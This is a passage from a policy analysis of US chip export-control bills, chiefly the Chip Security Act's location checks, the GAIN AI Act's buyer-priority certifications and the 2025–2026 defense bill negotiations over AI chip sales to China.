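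The announcement makes it harder to argue that location checks can't work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine.

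### Back doors and other objections

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A few days later it argued that chipmakers should never build in back doors or kill switches, because hackers would eventually find them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued against the bill, warning that location checks could create vulnerabilities in the systems that run on the chips.

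A location check requires less access to a chip than a remote off switch does. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, so nobody has to control the chip or read a customer's data. The software that answers these requests could still have flaws, but the risk is much smaller than with an off switch.

The bill's sponsors have also moved away from altering chips remotely. Under the June amendment, the bill does not direct BIS to require a kill switch, a "geofencing" mechanism (one that stops a chip from working outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware. This is weaker than banning such requirements, because the amendment also leaves BIS's other enforcement powers under ECRA unchanged. Chinese buyers would have little reason to be reassured, and buyers elsewhere might prefer a promise that BIS will never require a kill switch.

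The main privacy problem is the record BIS could keep. A ping reveals roughly which country a chip is in, but every version of the bill also lets BIS keep a record of each chip's location and current user. That record would show where much of the world's AI computing is and who uses it. The June text requires BIS to work out how its rules would apply in countries with data privacy laws, but it doesn't limit how long BIS may keep the record.

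Costs to the government look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expected BIS to need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. The office also found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only the duty to supply information. The office does not count license conditions as mandates, so the figure leaves out most of what exporters would spend on the checks.

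If one check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, a single round of pings to the 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence would produce 100 false alarms, which those ten employees might have to handle. The June amendment would therefore give companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before they had to report a failure.

The bill wouldn't cover chips that have already reached China. It would cover lawfully exported chips only if someone moved them to another country or transferred them to a new owner, though BIS could ask for software checks on older models in those cases. The checks also wouldn't stop a smuggled chip from working. BIS would learn from them that a chip was missing and who had it last, which is useful mainly if BIS then acts against that buyer.

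Supporters see a benefit for exporters too. Cotton argued that better security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*). The bill calls for the Commerce Secretary to recommend looser controls for chips with these mechanisms, but it does not require BIS to adopt the recommendations.

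### Megaspeed and remote use

Locating a chip does not show who is using it. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every ping, audit and inventory will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law. Nvidia said it had looked into the company and had no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products.

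If smugglers moved some of Megaspeed's chips to China, the location checks in the Chip Security Act might have caught it. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers rented them, the checks would have found nothing wrong, and such rentals were generally legal at the time. BIS would need information about who rents the chips, which is the subject of its November 2026 rule on data centers abroad.

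## The GAIN AI Act and the defense bill fights of 2025 and 2026

The GAIN AI Act would have let BIS license chip sales to China only after American buyers had a chance to buy the same chips. Congress left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act in the next defense bill.

### What a seller had to certify

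Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed GAIN in September 2025 and introduced a more detailed version on November 6, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), numbered S. 3150. Their four cosponsors included Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. Under S. 3150, a company applying to sell chips to a buyer from a country of concern would have had to certify that:

- American buyers had a right of first refusal, meaning a chance to buy the chips before the foreign customer;
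- it had no backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one made with similar processes or supplies;
- it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog, or reducing critical production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS would have had to deny any application without the certification. With it, BIS could still say no.

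The bill covered data-center chips classified under 3A090, similar products, and chips above a set of limits on computing power, density and bandwidth. The bandwidth limit, the same as in Mast's bill, extended coverage to the H20. The countries of concern were those under American arms embargoes or certain terrorism-related controls, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counted about two dozen, far more than the AI OVERWATCH Act names. As in Mast's bill, a Chinese company could not avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in another country.

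### One batch, two buyers

Suppose Nvidia has 10,000 H200s that it wants to sell to a Chinese internet company, and an American cloud company wants 6,000 of them.

Nvidia would first publish a notice that the chips were available, without having to reveal the Chinese company's name or the price. American buyers would have at least 15 business days to respond. If the cloud company asked for its 6,000 chips in that time, it would have another 15 business days to take "material steps" toward the purchase. BIS would define those steps, which might include a deposit or a signed contract. If the cloud company met that deadline, Nvidia would have to give it priority, leaving 4,000 chips for the Chinese buyer.

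If an American university and a larger American customer both wanted the same chips, the bill would not let officials choose between them. Nvidia could sell everything to the larger customer, so GAIN protected small buyers less than its sponsors implied when they talked about start-ups.

Nvidia could then apply to sell the remaining 4,000 only if it could also sign the backlog certification. A single documented order that Nvidia had not filled within normal delivery times could count as a backlog. The order might not have to be for H200s. B200s use the same type of high-bandwidth memory and a similar manufacturing process, so one late B200 order from a start-up might stop the sale.

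The backlog test was therefore probably stricter than the right of first refusal. The production test could be even stricter, because when factories are full, almost any chip made for China takes capacity that an American order could have used.

### How the text changed

The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), was broader and less precise than the November bill. On October 31, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885, a House bill also titled the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

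| | September amendment | H.R. 5885 (October) | S. 3150 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to American buyers | Price, quantity and other terms, with an online portal | Contents left to BIS | Contents left to BIS, with no duty to publish prices or customer names |
| Time to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Backlog | Not defined | Documented requests not filled in normal delivery times | Same |
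| Forecast of future shortages | No time limit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chips not meant for data centers | Covered if powerful enough | Excluded | Excluded |
| License exemption for trusted American companies | No | Yes | Yes |

The September text would apparently have covered some gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, whose memory bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes per second exceeds the amendment's limit of 1,400. The amendment also included a nonbinding declaration that BIS should deny licenses for the most powerful chips, those scoring 4,800 or more. The later bills dropped that declaration.

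The exemption for trusted companies, which Mast's bill later adopted, was a large addition. Cloud companies had more to gain from supplying their own foreign data centers without export licenses than from priority in buying chips.

### The defense bill of 2025

The defense bill sets policy for the military, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers often attach measures that might not get a vote on their own. In September, Moolenaar filed an amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee, to add GAIN language to the House's bill, but the House passed the bill without that language.

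GAIN did better in the Senate. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment", and leaders included it in a package of amendments they considered noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The Senate passed the whole defense bill on October 9, by 77 votes to 20 according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Senators did not vote on GAIN separately, so the 77 votes are weak evidence of how many of them supported it.

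Microsoft backed the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill, and that the AI company Anthropic did too. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all needed large numbers of AI chips and competed with Chinese companies.

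Nvidia said the bill tried to solve a problem that did not exist and would restrict competition worldwide. Brookings argued that the certification would undermine the global market for American chips. A customer that can lose its order to an American company weeks after agreeing to buy has good reason to look for another supplier. But the damage would mostly have been limited to buyers from the two dozen countries, and American policy already made supply to the largest of them, China, unreliable.

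White House officials also urged Congress to reject GAIN. On December 3, 2025, Jensen Huang met Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee and told reporters that GAIN would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. Negotiators released the final defense bill without GAIN on December 7. Trump announced the H200 sales the next day. He signed the defense bill on December 18, the same day Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act.

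Faisal recounts that Nvidia lobbied for GAIN's removal with White House backing. White House opposition probably mattered more than GAIN's absence from the House bill. That absence made GAIN easier to drop, but it doesn't fully explain the removal, because Congress kept a version of the limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which were also only in the Senate's bill.

### Were American buyers short of chips?

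The September amendment stated as fact that Americans had to wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips, partly because production for China was using up factory capacity. After the Senate vote, Warren said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that American customers should not be "forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants".

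Computing power was scarce. Huang said in November 2025 that cloud companies' Nvidia chips were "sold out". But Nvidia explained that this meant customers had rented all the chips already installed, and that it could still fill new orders. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's main problem was a lack of electric power, and that it might have chips it could not plug in.

There is little evidence that China was causing the shortage at the time. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than a tenth of one percent of its $57 billion in revenue. Stopping those sales would hardly have shortened anyone's wait.

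GAIN's supporters had a better case about future sales. Nvidia was developing the B30A, a chip for China based on its newer Blackwell design and more powerful than the H100, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the bill. Large sales of the B30A would have competed with American companies' Blackwell orders for manufacturing capacity.

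Even if Nvidia was right that nobody was waiting, it could have had good reasons to oppose these terms. Certifying that nobody was waiting should have been easy, but Nvidia would also have had to forecast its supply a year ahead, with penalties for misrepresentation, and one late order could have blocked a sale.

### What remains of GAIN

Mast's December 2025 bill kept the idea of protecting American supply, but BIS, rather than the seller, would have to certify that supply was protected. The 2026 versions made that certification easier to sign. No version gave American companies a right of first refusal.

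The seller's own certification survives in BIS's January 2026 rule, though only for H200-class sales to China.

### The three-bill package of 2026

On July 14, 2026, Senator Jim Banks announced that the Senate's new defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) described the act as codifying Trump's restrictions on the most advanced chips. That was partly accurate, since Trump had excluded Blackwell chips from the H200 announcement.

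The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act joined it. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment to China, including by foreign companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China can't easily replace their machines, so the act could slow its production of alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

On July 17, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains. The House passed its own defense bill five days later. The Senate bill already contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, so negotiators could consider it whether or not the House adopted Mast's amendment.

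In September, Nvidia and AMD were again lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

In November, Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang later testified that he never gave her sensitive information. He soon returned, but the episode drew attention to Nvidia's sales while negotiators were working on the defense bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that he saw a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

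### The negotiated terms

House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three measures, and Bloomberg reported in early December that they expected to release the text within days. The known terms come from Faisal's summary of December 4:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, a 30-day window for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips, and provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.
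- **Chip Security Act:** location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** 150 days for partner countries to align their controls with American ones. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier version would have banned servicing outright.

The ban on Blackwell sales could last much longer than 18 months if the new text works like the earlier 2026 texts of the AI OVERWATCH Act. In those texts, the waiting period only delayed BIS's power to change the chip thresholds, and the ban would have continued unless BIS acted.

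The ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because it can't sell Blackwell chips to China now. The company has also told investors to expect no revenue from the country. ASML has more to lose in the near term, because China is expected to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

The 30-day window is closer to Mast's version than to Banks's April bill, which had no disapproval procedure. The window's value depends on details not yet public, especially whether supporters could force a vote. The reported terms also leave unclear whether the bill would cancel existing licenses, which matters for any of the 879,000 approved chips that have not shipped.

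The remote-access provisions overlap with BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centers. If enacted, they would be harder to undo than the rule, which BIS can rewrite without Congress.

### The case for a bill without them

A defense bill without the chip measures would be easier to pass and would not tie military policy to a dispute over trade. Members often vote within days of seeing the final text, and they can't reject one chip provision without rejecting the whole bill. That is a poor way to examine technical thresholds that BIS may be unable to change for 18 months or more. A fixed ban would also leave the president less to offer in talks with Beijing, and the MATCH Act could antagonize allies whose cooperation the controls depend on.

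Supporters can point out that Congress passed ECRA as part of the 2018 defense bill, so there is precedent for including export controls in defense bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by a wide margin and the Chip Security Act unanimously. A president could also veto the measures more easily if Congress passed them separately.

The argument for flexibility is harder to answer. Supporters of the ban see the loss of flexibility as a benefit because they don't want the best chips offered as a concession in trade talks. Whether they are right depends on how much American chips would help China and what Beijing would give up to get them.

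### Why the package got further than GAIN

In 2025 only the Senate's defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, and the White House worked to get the act removed. In 2026 the leaders of both chambers agreed to include the chip measures.

Lawmakers and advocates said the Huang affair had made passage more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The package had already entered the Senate bill in July, four months before the reports of the affair. But GAIN had reached the same stage in 2025 and still failed, so the affair may have helped the package survive the final negotiations. Mast's release of the license records on November 19 probably helped too, because it gave members a large number to object to.

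The contents of the measures may also have mattered. GAIN would have complicated sales that Trump was about to permit, while the Blackwell ban would put an existing restriction into law. Softer terms for companies such as ASML probably made the MATCH Act easier to accept. These are inferences from the timing and the texts, and no public record shows which factor changed the most minds.

Trump's position on the package was unclear in early December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he publicly supported Huang and called him twice during Huang's absence from Nvidia. A veto would mean rejecting the entire defense bill. Trump did that once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

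### The endorsement and hearing of December 3

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. He first signaled his support on December 3, 2026, shortly before opening a hearing with Huang, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Scott said national security "is still being jeopardized" and told Nvidia to preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren blamed the Trump administration as well as Huang. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

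Huang's written testimony to the committee came close to endorsing GAIN's main principle. He wrote that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Banks reminded him that Nvidia had fought the bill a year earlier. Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it, then asked, "And now you're saying you're for it?"
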